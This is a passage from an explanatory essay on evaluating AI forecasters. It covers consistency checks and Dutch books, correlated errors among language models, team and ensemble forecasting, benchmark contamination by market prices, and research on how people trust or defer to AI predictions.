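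A heavy burden of proof has a drawback, because a judge without a score relies on her own impressions, which nobody has validated either. If Angelova and colleagues are right about most judges, banning a mediocre score could make decisions worse. The fairest standard is probably whether judges decide better with the score than without it. Dane County and Utah have shown that courts can run trials to find out.

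## Cross-checking AI forecasters: consistency tests and shared errors

A court can run a trial of its risk score, but the results take months or years, and someone who asks an AI forecaster about the 2030s has to wait even longer to see whether it was right. But she can find some of the forecaster's mistakes today by asking it several related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent.

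Suppose a model gives a government a 60% chance of falling before June and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance of surviving until then. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. If each is the price of a bet that pays 1 when it wins, a trader who sells both bets collects 1.10 and pays out exactly 1, because the government will either fall or survive. She is certain to gain 0.10, even if she knows nothing about politics. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. It shows that at least one of the model's forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

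### Finding errors without knowing the answers

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed tests of this kind for AI systems whose answers people can't judge one by one. They began with chess, where programs have been far better than people for decades. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Yet when the researchers did this, Leela Chess Zero, a very accurate program, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. A beginner could spot such mistakes, but large ones were rare. On Leela's scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the estimates differed by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of 200,000 positions.

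They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time, 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. They measured each failure on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | Requirement | GPT-3.5, strong failures | GPT-4, strong failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
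| Monotonicity | Forecasts of a sprint record, say, never get slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Each check has its own scale, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-4 was clearly better at the simple checks and not much better at the hardest one. Random variation between answers explained little of the inconsistency. Asking the same question four times in identical words produced less than a fifth as many strong failures as paraphrasing it.

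They also told the models to write out the opposite question first and answer both. GPT-4's strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose from 13 questions in 104 to 18. The rise is small, but there is no sign here that fixing one kind of inconsistency fixes the others.

One of their tests would interest a defendant like Eric Loomis. They gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 people from ProPublica's COMPAS data and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases it denied bail, then granted it when the researchers made the person's criminal record worse. A lawyer with access to the model could show a judge that her client would have got bail if his criminal record had been worse. She could do this without knowing what thousands of other people later did, or what her client would have done if released.

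### Does inconsistency predict inaccuracy?

A forecaster could fail these tests in ways that hardly matter. To find out whether less consistent forecasters are also less accurate, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared models' consistency with their accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using questions with answers that the researchers had but the models did not.

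1. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that an AI model had written from news articles. All of them concerned events after the models' training data ended.
2. Another model combined these into sets of logically related questions. For example, a set might ask about P, about Q, about both happening and about at least one happening.
3. They put each question to the forecaster separately.
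4. They scored each set on ten checks, by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the inconsistency score is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues used for failure. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they score about 0.057. The higher score makes sense because a forecaster who gives an event 89% should give its negation 11%, and answering 1% instead of 11% is a much worse error than answering 60% instead of 50%.

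By this standard o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the sets. Among the forecasters tested, less consistent ones also tended to have worse Brier scores, but the strength of the correlation depended on the check. It was strongest for the conditional check, which requires the chance of P times the chance of Q given P to equal the chance of both. Inconsistency on that check had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that failed it more often were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

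Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers "50%" to every question passes the negation check. It passes seven of their ten checks in total. It fails the conditional check because the probability it gives for both events together should be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, but it still gives 0.5. This may be one reason that check was more informative.

The correlations don't show that inconsistency causes inaccuracy, because they come from a handful of models and better models are often better at everything. A further experiment by Paleka and colleagues suggests that it mostly doesn't. They built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. It became more consistent on the checks they had designed it to pass, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

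Consistency checks are most useful for questions about the distant future. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks that anyone can run on a forecaster now, using questions that can't be scored until 2028.

### Better models, and the phone battery

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they asked 14 such overlapping questions in separate sessions, then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked.

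This number is also the smallest margin within which someone could adjust each probability to make the whole set consistent. In the example of the government, the trader gains 0.10 on two bets, or 0.05 per unit staked, and lowering each probability by 0.05 would make them consistent. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point, while the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, or about 20 percentage points.

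The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more consistent models were usually more accurate (the rank correlation was 0.91). Some models' training data ended after the test period, so they may have seen the outcomes, which could have improved their accuracy scores. This doesn't invalidate the consistency test, because it never uses the outcomes.

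Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar added notes such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and some made the model about ten times as inconsistent. Optimism about the stock and an amateur's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% had the largest effect. Repeating the same question would not have exposed this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical all five times.

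When the model was given all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Testers therefore have to ask the questions in separate conversations, because a model that can see both versions of a question can make its answers consistent without knowing anything more about the stock. Apollo could likewise avoid contradicting Zeus once Agesipolis had told him what Zeus said.

### Consistent and still wrong

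A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of a coup and a 10% chance of no coup is consistent, even if the country hasn't had a coup for two centuries. So is someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, an example from Andrews and Sarkar. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if they can all be derived from a single assignment of likelihoods to the possible outcomes, whether or not that assignment is realistic.

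Developers can gain only so much from consistency checks. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) measured coherence by how much money a trader could make from a model's answers. It found that larger models looked more coherent partly because they gave more confident but degenerate answers, which the measure couldn't distinguish from real coherence. It also found that training a model to reduce the trader's profit improved its factual accuracy, so the training may still be useful.

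Training a model to forecast better can also leave some of its forecasts inconsistent with each other. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small forecasting model whose training reduced the profit a trader could make from its inconsistencies by 15% across all the checks. But that profit rose by 46% on the negation check, which tests whether the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%.

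A failed check is therefore much better evidence than a passed one. If a model gives an event and its opposite 60% each, a user knows that something is wrong and can ask for the reasoning. If it gives them 60% and 40%, she has ruled out only one kind of mistake. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no errors with their own tests doesn't mean there are none.

### What agreement is worth when the source knows something

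The Zande asked their oracle each question twice, reversing it the second time. This rule does not raise accuracy above 50% when an oracle answers at random, but it can improve accuracy substantially when the source is usually right.

Suppose a forecaster is asked each yes-or-no question in two forms and is right 80% of the time on each form. If its errors on the two forms are independent, both answers will be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). In the other 32% of cases, the answers contradict each other and the result is void. About 94% of the remaining results (0.64 / 0.68) are right, so the check cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6% but leaves almost a third of the questions unanswered.

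If the forecaster makes the same mistake on both forms of a question, its answers always agree but are still right only 80% of the time, so the check increases people's confidence without giving them more reason for it.

A majority vote among three forecasters works similarly. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time.

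Real forecasters fall in between. The table models them as giving identical answers on some share of questions and erring independently on the rest.

| Share of questions with identical answers | Void results when asked both ways | Accuracy of answers that agree | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 94% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 16% | 86% | 84.8% |
| 80% | 6% | 82% | 81.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

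A forecaster that repeats its mistakes contradicts itself less often, so a consistency test catches fewer of its errors. If a user finds that her forecaster contradicts itself only 2% of the time, it may be right 99% of the time and make independent errors, or it may be right 80% of the time and repeat nearly all its mistakes. She can't tell which without checking some of its forecasts against outcomes.

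Taking the majority answer can also reduce accuracy. If three independent forecasters each get a type of question right 40% of the time, their majority answer is right about 35% of the time.

### How much AI errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often AI models make the same mistake on multiple-choice exam questions. In one set of results, with 71 models and more than 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

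Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture, but the effects were small. In the larger set, having the same developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points and having the same architecture by about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so leading models tend to be less useful as checks on one another.

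Models can share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict without sharing a defect, because some exam questions have a tempting wrong answer that would catch out careful people too. But the cause matters little to a user who wants one model to catch another's errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. If each of the 15 had been right 80% of the time with independent errors, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

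Studies of forecasting use a formula for how many independent forecasters a group is worth. If n equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) uses the same formula for voting and gives the example of a committee of a thousand whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1. It is worth about ten independent voters.

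The measured correlations are much higher than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different models. By the formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (the paper gives 1.3). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model trading in a market were equivalent to about 1.4 forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek predicted share prices, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent. The 64.9% figure implies that each model alone was right about 60% of the time, so voting did not improve accuracy.

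Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical on every toss, a correlation of 1. Elections and ceasefires also involve luck that no forecaster could have foreseen, and it affects everyone's errors in the same direction. So a correlation of 0.77 doesn't show that the models share 77% of their faults. A fairer test would compare it with the correlation between good human forecasters' errors on the same questions. Still, as the formula implies, averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, whether it came from bad data or bad luck.

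Other kinds of forecasting models also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the models that teams submitted to a US government hub for forecasting COVID-19 cases. Combining them would have improved accuracy by 97% if their errors had been independent and unbiased, but the actual improvement was 34%. Many of the models belonged to a few families whose members made almost the same errors.

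### Teams of bots

Metaculus has tested whether more AI forecasters make a better team. In the summer 2026 contest, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, at −0.26 points a question. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Metaculus had examined team size more closely in the spring contest, which had 173 bots. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. A team of four did best, though the differences among these small teams could easily have been luck. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50 bots.

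On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. A few bots with extreme forecasts can't move a median much, but in a team of 173 the median depends on the bots in the middle, and most of the team was much weaker than the top ten. Overlapping research probably also limited how much the larger teams could gain. The winning bot, the best open-source bot and Metaculus's own bots all found news through the same service, AskNews. If AskNews missed a story, many of the bots could have missed it too.

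Two features of this contest are worth copying. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots couldn't use them. It also chose the ten best bots by their scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer, then compared those bots with the professionals on different questions, so a bot that reached the top ten by luck was no more likely than the others to be lucky in the comparison.

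### The price that everyone had seen

ForecastBench did not separate its forecasters in this way. On market questions, it showed them the platform's current price or probability. *The copier line*, published in August 2026, used this to test whether they had added anything. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None reliably beat it after correcting for the number of tests, which was necessary because a few entrants would look better than the market by luck alone.

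Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Each would have passed if it had been the only entrant tested (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Other people had already singled out both, so it is reasonable to take their results more seriously than the best scores from a search through 527 entrants.

The analysis describes its benchmark as the price that entrants were shown, but its main test used the price on the day forecasts were due. That made the test harder, because the price in the prompt was ten days older and somewhat less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. In a separate comparison using the older price, about three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than copying that price would have. The rest did better, but the comparison doesn't account for luck.

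Weaker forecasters did much better when they had the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its index without it, barely better than answering "50%" every time. They scored 68.1 with it, and would have scored about 70.9 if they had just repeated it. Some entrants seem to have done little more than that. One anonymous system's forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price 67% of the time, and Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given. A close match doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters should often agree, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too.

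Using a market price is sensible for someone who wants the best single forecast, but it is misleading to count the resulting forecasts as separate opinions. Suppose a market gives a ceasefire a 36% chance of lasting, and five AI systems that have seen this price answer between 34% and 38%. A minister may feel sure of the figure because six sources agree, but she has little more than one independent source. If the market overlooked something, the five systems could easily have repeated its mistake.

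Hiding the price makes the forecasts more independent but, on the baseline models' results, far less accurate. A user can get some of both benefits by collecting one forecast from each system before giving it the price and another afterwards. The first shows what the system predicts on its own, and the second is probably more accurate.

### What real separation would take

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that getting a second opinion from a different company's model removes only a little of the overlap in errors. Giving the forecasters different evidence seems to help more. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gave AI agents overlapping sets of documents and combined their forecasts. The combined forecasts were about equally good whether the agents shared 30%, 50% or 70% of their reading, and much worse when they all read the same documents. A user may therefore not need to keep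 her forecasters' sources completely separate.

Adding a forecaster that uses a different method can also improve an average, even if that forecaster is less accurate. Suppose a forecaster of oil prices typically misses by $10. Averaging its forecasts with those of another that also misses by $10 reduces the typical miss to about $9.75 if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them instead with those of a forecaster that typically misses by $12 reduces it to about $8.50 if the correlation is only 0.2. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on Metaculus questions. The best combinations mixed accurate models that differed from one another, and Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less like those of the other leading models.

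A different second source helps only if it is also good enough, as the 274 bots show. For a question about a coup, a user might combine a language model that has read the news, a statistical model built on past coups, and a regional specialist who has seen neither forecast.

The forecasters should not see one another's answers until each has recorded its own. Even then, a leading question can push them all toward the same error. In the story, Sennacherib's groups of diviners could not confer, but they all heard the same leading question. Andrews and Sarkar's note about a gut feeling of 70% suggests that AI models can be led in a similar way. If a minister's office tells every system what the minister expects, it may get back several versions of her opinion. It could instead leave her view out and ask half of the systems the question in its opposite form.

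A user can measure whether the sources are really separate if she has each one's past forecasts on the same questions, along with the outcomes. She can then check whether the second source tended to be closer when the first was badly wrong. ForecastBench publishes its entrants' forecasts, so she could make this comparison for those systems before paying for a second opinion.

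## How people use AI forecasts, and what human interpreters add

A user who has gathered several separate forecasts must still decide how far to trust them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's incorrect prediction and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. These definitions suit yes-or-no advice. When the forecasts are probabilities, users err by giving the forecaster too much or too little weight over many questions.

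### Losing faith in an algorithm, and preferring one

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave people tasks such as predicting business students' performance from their application records. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

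Like Deuteronomy's rule against prophets whose predictions fail, this reaction would soon lead people to abandon even a good forecaster of probabilities.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their guess. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from people. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and this made them less accurate.

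The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had mostly not watched the algorithm make mistakes.

### What people learn from a bad adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied advisers that could argue. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the student's group, that answer was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model disagreed with every student on a question that student had felt unsure about.

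| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Given how unsure the students were, about 40% would have switched by chance. Those in the first group behaved sensibly, since an unsure person should probably follow an adviser who has been right four times out of four. The 61% is harder to defend, because an adviser who is always wrong about two-option questions is as useful as one who is always right: you can pick the other answer. Most of these students still let their adviser persuade them, even though they had noticed its errors and rated it as wrong much more often than the first group did.

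Later experiments ended with a question that people felt sure about, and some of the experiments did not tell them the correct answers. In the researchers' summary figures, people who learned the answers followed a reliable model 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a good record no longer made people more likely to follow the model. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

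These were quiz questions, and few companies tell their products to mislead users. But forecasting usually gives people slower and less clear feedback than a quiz.

Presenting the advice better may not help either. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People overrode it in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They would have done better by always following the AI, because even if everyone who rejected wrong advice had then chosen the right answer, people would have been right only 63.9% of the time. A richer display made people trust the AI more but didn't make them better at judging its advice. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

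### Belief in predictions that nobody made

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would believe predictions falsely attributed to an AI. They had 238 people fill in fake astrological and personality assessments and play an investment game. Each person then read made-up predictions about their investing, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones.

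In the study's reference group, which had received good news, people rated the validity of the AI predictions at 5.1 out of 7. They rated astrology 0.66 points lower and personality psychology about the same. Bad news lowered the ratings by 1.19 points, nearly twice the gap between AI and astrology. So whether people liked a prediction seems to have mattered more than whether it supposedly came from a computer or a horoscope. King Ahab similarly hated the prophet Micaiah because he never prophesied anything good about him.

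People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, which Lee and colleagues call "rational superstition". This could partly be because some people give high ratings to whatever they read. But people who scored higher on a separate questionnaire about paranormal beliefs also rated the AI predictions higher. Scores on the questionnaire ran from 15 to 95, and people who scored 20 points higher gave ratings about 0.4 points higher on average. The researchers found no evidence that analytic thinkers were more or less likely to believe the predictions.

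Participants could not check a track record for any of the three sources, so the experiment shows how people judge predictions when they have little evidence of their accuracy. Participants might have been more discriminating if they had seen a record.

### Forecasters with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI advice improves real forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

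Compared with the control group, people's errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the bad one, though the difference between the two assistants could easily be luck. Excluding one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, changed the reductions to 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one.

Surprisingly, even the bad assistant helped. When the researchers asked it directly, it forecast nearly six times the true number of migrants and 46% too many commercial flights. Yet its users had the smallest errors of any group on the flights question, so they can't simply have copied its forecast, unless it gave them different numbers in conversation. They may have learned from it roughly how large the number was, or distrusted it and thought harder.

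*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment did not isolate the reason for the improvement. The experiment also did not test whether people with an AI do better than the AI alone. That question matters more now that AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best humans.

Ming (2026) made that comparison in a small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Ming scored 77 people on questions from the betting site Polymarket and sorted the 42 who had help from an AI by how they had used it.

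| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |

The people who used the AI to check a guess did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" to every question. Ming thinks they used the AI to confirm their guesses rather than challenge them. If so, a second opinion can do harm when the person asking for it only wants support.

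These results need a larger replication, which Ming is planning. The two groups with the most striking results had nine people each. The people who reasoned with the AI also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and ability, so we can't tell how much their method helped. The people who adopted the AI's answers should have been about as accurate as the AI, but they did worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 0.071.

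If many people copied AI forecasts, human errors would start to resemble the AI's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the answers that AI models later gave, but this could be because both were moving towards the truth. The result is only weak reassurance, because the test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are more skilled than most people who consult an AI.

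### Should an authority's answer replace your own reasons?

Philosophers were arguing about how to defer to experts before AI forecasters existed. Joseph Raz, writing about law and government, held that an authority's instruction should replace the reasons people would otherwise act on. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to beliefs. She holds that if a doctor knows far more than you about your illness, the doctor's diagnosis should replace your own reasoning, not just add to it. The main argument for this is that if the doctor is right more often than you are, you will tend to be less accurate whenever you let your own opinion pull you away from the diagnosis.

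Jennifer Lackey and others reply that people should give an authority's word a lot of weight but still count their own evidence. Lackey worries partly about people who trust a bad authority. A sect member who has replaced all his own reasons with the leader's word has no reasons left for doubting the leader when the leader is wrong.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this dispute to "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning AI systems that are reliably better placed than their users to answer some kind of question. Lange thinks few current systems meet this standard. He also thinks that letting an AI's answer replace your own reasons is riskier than letting a human expert's answer do so. The AI may not offer any reasons in their place, and its answers show no hesitation when they are uncertain. Users who know its impressive record may assume it has already taken into account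 everything they know.

Lange's rule is to defer to such a system by default, except in four cases:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of Lange's exceptions applies, the user defers to the AI and gives her own reasons no weight, although Lange presents the approach as a way of weighing those reasons against the AI's answer. This makes it close to Zagzebski's position with a list of exceptions. The last exception is very broad, since users can nearly always think of something the AI might have missed.

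### When a human improves an AI's forecast

Whether people should replace their own view or weigh it depends largely on how much their errors overlap with the AI's. Suppose an AI's inflation forecasts are typically off by 1 percentage point and an economist's by 2, and neither tends to be too high or too low. The error variance, which is the average squared miss, is then 1 for the AI and 4 for the economist. If the economist gets a weight of w, the AI gets 1 − w and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the combined forecast has an error variance of

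4w² + (1 − w)² + 4ρw(1 − w).

This is smallest when

w = (1 − 2ρ) / (5 − 4ρ).

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the economist | Error variance with the best weight | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 0.80 | 2.05 |

The economist should get a fifth of the weight if her errors are independent of the AI's, and none if the correlation between them is 0.5. In general, a less accurate human should get some weight only if the correlation is lower than the AI's typical miss divided by the human's, which is 1/2 in this example.

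When the correlation between their errors is above 0.5, the best weight on the economist's forecast is negative. With a correlation of 0.8, if the AI forecasts 3% inflation and the economist forecasts 6%, the best estimate is 2%. She tends to make the same errors as the AI, only larger, so when her forecast is higher than the AI's, the AI's is probably too high as well. Forecasters need a long record to measure the correlation before they use a negative weight.

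The track-record argument therefore holds only for some people. If the economist's errors have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the AI's, giving her own view any positive weight makes the forecast worse. If the errors are independent, ignoring her view wastes information, but even then she improves on the AI only if she gives her view less than 40% of the weight. If she tends to favour her own opinion and can't judge the right weight, she may do best to adopt the AI's answer.

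The case for adding human forecasters is much stronger when they are as accurate as the AI. If both have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the two forecasts equally reduces the variance by 10%. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, recommends using superforecasters together with AI. The arithmetic supports that advice, but a client would have to decide whether a modest gain is worth the price.

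The correlation between human and AI errors is uncertain. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench and found a correlation of 0.963, which would leave people little room to improve on the AI's forecasts. But the human forecasts in that data had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what someone would get by answering "50%" every time. This is hard to reconcile with ForecastBench's results for ordinary people, so the correlation may not be reliable.

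In their second data set, which contained forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.216. People were more accurate than the AI on these, and adding the AI's forecasts to theirs reduced the error by about 3%. When the researchers prompted the model to reason as a contrarian, its forecasts became less accurate, but its errors tended to go in the opposite direction from people's. Combining these forecasts with people's reduced the error by about 6%.

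Byun and Wilder also prove that it is harder to benefit from an AI when you don't know how accurate it is. If you knew exactly how its errors were related to yours, you could benefit from any new information in its forecasts. If you know only that it is at least somewhat informative, you can still be sure of a gain when its errors are unrelated to yours or tend to go in the opposite direction. If its errors tend to go in the same direction as yours, you can be sure of a gain only when the AI is accurate enough, and you are inaccurate enough, to make up for the overlap.

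A human interpreter can share an AI's mistakes without consulting it, because AI models learn from human writing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that Metaculus forecasters' errors across topics before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with those of later AI models. The correlation is based on only five topics, so it is a rough guide at best.

### What an interpreter needs to know

A less accurate interpreter therefore needs information that the model lacks to improve on its forecasts. An analyst who reads the same news as the model but reasons less well about it will mostly repeat its errors and add some of her own. She can help if, for example, a union official has just told her that a strike will begin on Monday.

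The extra information also has to help predict the outcome. Live aircraft data may help hurricane forecasters anticipate sudden changes in wind speed, but the judges who jailed more people with out-of-state addresses relied on a fact that predicted little.

De Neufville describes how people can still fill some gaps left by AI forecasters, which can't open some web pages that people can read and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. But AI forecasters read sources that few human forecasters would. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Developers can probably fix the web page problem fairly easily, so interpreters may not keep that advantage.

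When the analyst does know something new, she will usually do better to tell the AI and ask for another forecast than to average in her own estimate. She should tell it about the strike but not what she thinks will follow, so that she doesn't lead it towards her conclusion.

Interpreters can also ask whether an accurate forecast serves the right goal. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) mentions a field study of bakeries in which AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. One possible reason is that a shop that bakes only what it expects to sell will sometimes run out. Someone had to judge how bad running out was compared with wasting bread, because a sales forecast doesn't include that judgment.

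But interpreters can use a forecast to avoid responsibility. CASTAC's *On Algorithmic Divination*, an essay on an anthropology blog, points out that people choose what goes into an algorithm and decide what its output means. Because the answer seems to come from the machine, nobody has to defend it as their own. The essay adds that people may explain away an algorithm's failures as outliers or blame biased training data. Some training data is biased, just as some Zande poison was too strong, so each explanation needs to be checked.

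### A treaty that two AI forecasters thought unlikely

People can make similar excuses for rejecting a forecast. Scott Alexander gives a candid example in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 1% and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. Alexander's movement had been putting its money and energy into achieving such a treaty.

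He did not defer to the forecasts, because he thought the question was outside what AI forecasters are probably good at. But he admitted that it looked bad to "reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview".

His reply matches the first of Lange's exceptions, and he has a point. AI forecasters' track records come mostly from short-range questions on topics such as elections and prices, not from unprecedented treaties. The rough agreement between the two systems is weak evidence, since AI models make many of the same errors.

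Alexander also says that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the overall result doesn't show whether the experts did better on AI. Even if they did, someone who is good at predicting how fast AI will improve may not be good at predicting what agreements two governments will sign.

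The weakness of Alexander's reply is that he could use it against almost any unwelcome long-range forecast. Earlier in the essay, he asked the two systems whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave chances of 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, and he was pleased that the forecasts agreed. Although he said the ideal test would be to wait until 2040, he didn't object that this question, too, was very different from those on which AI forecasters have built their track records.

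His reply would be more convincing if he had decided which questions to trust the systems on before he saw their answers. If he had written in June that he would rely on them only for events within the next year, his refusal in July would have followed from a rule. He would also have had to apply that rule to good news, and tell his readers to ignore the forecast even if the systems had given the treaty a 60% chance.

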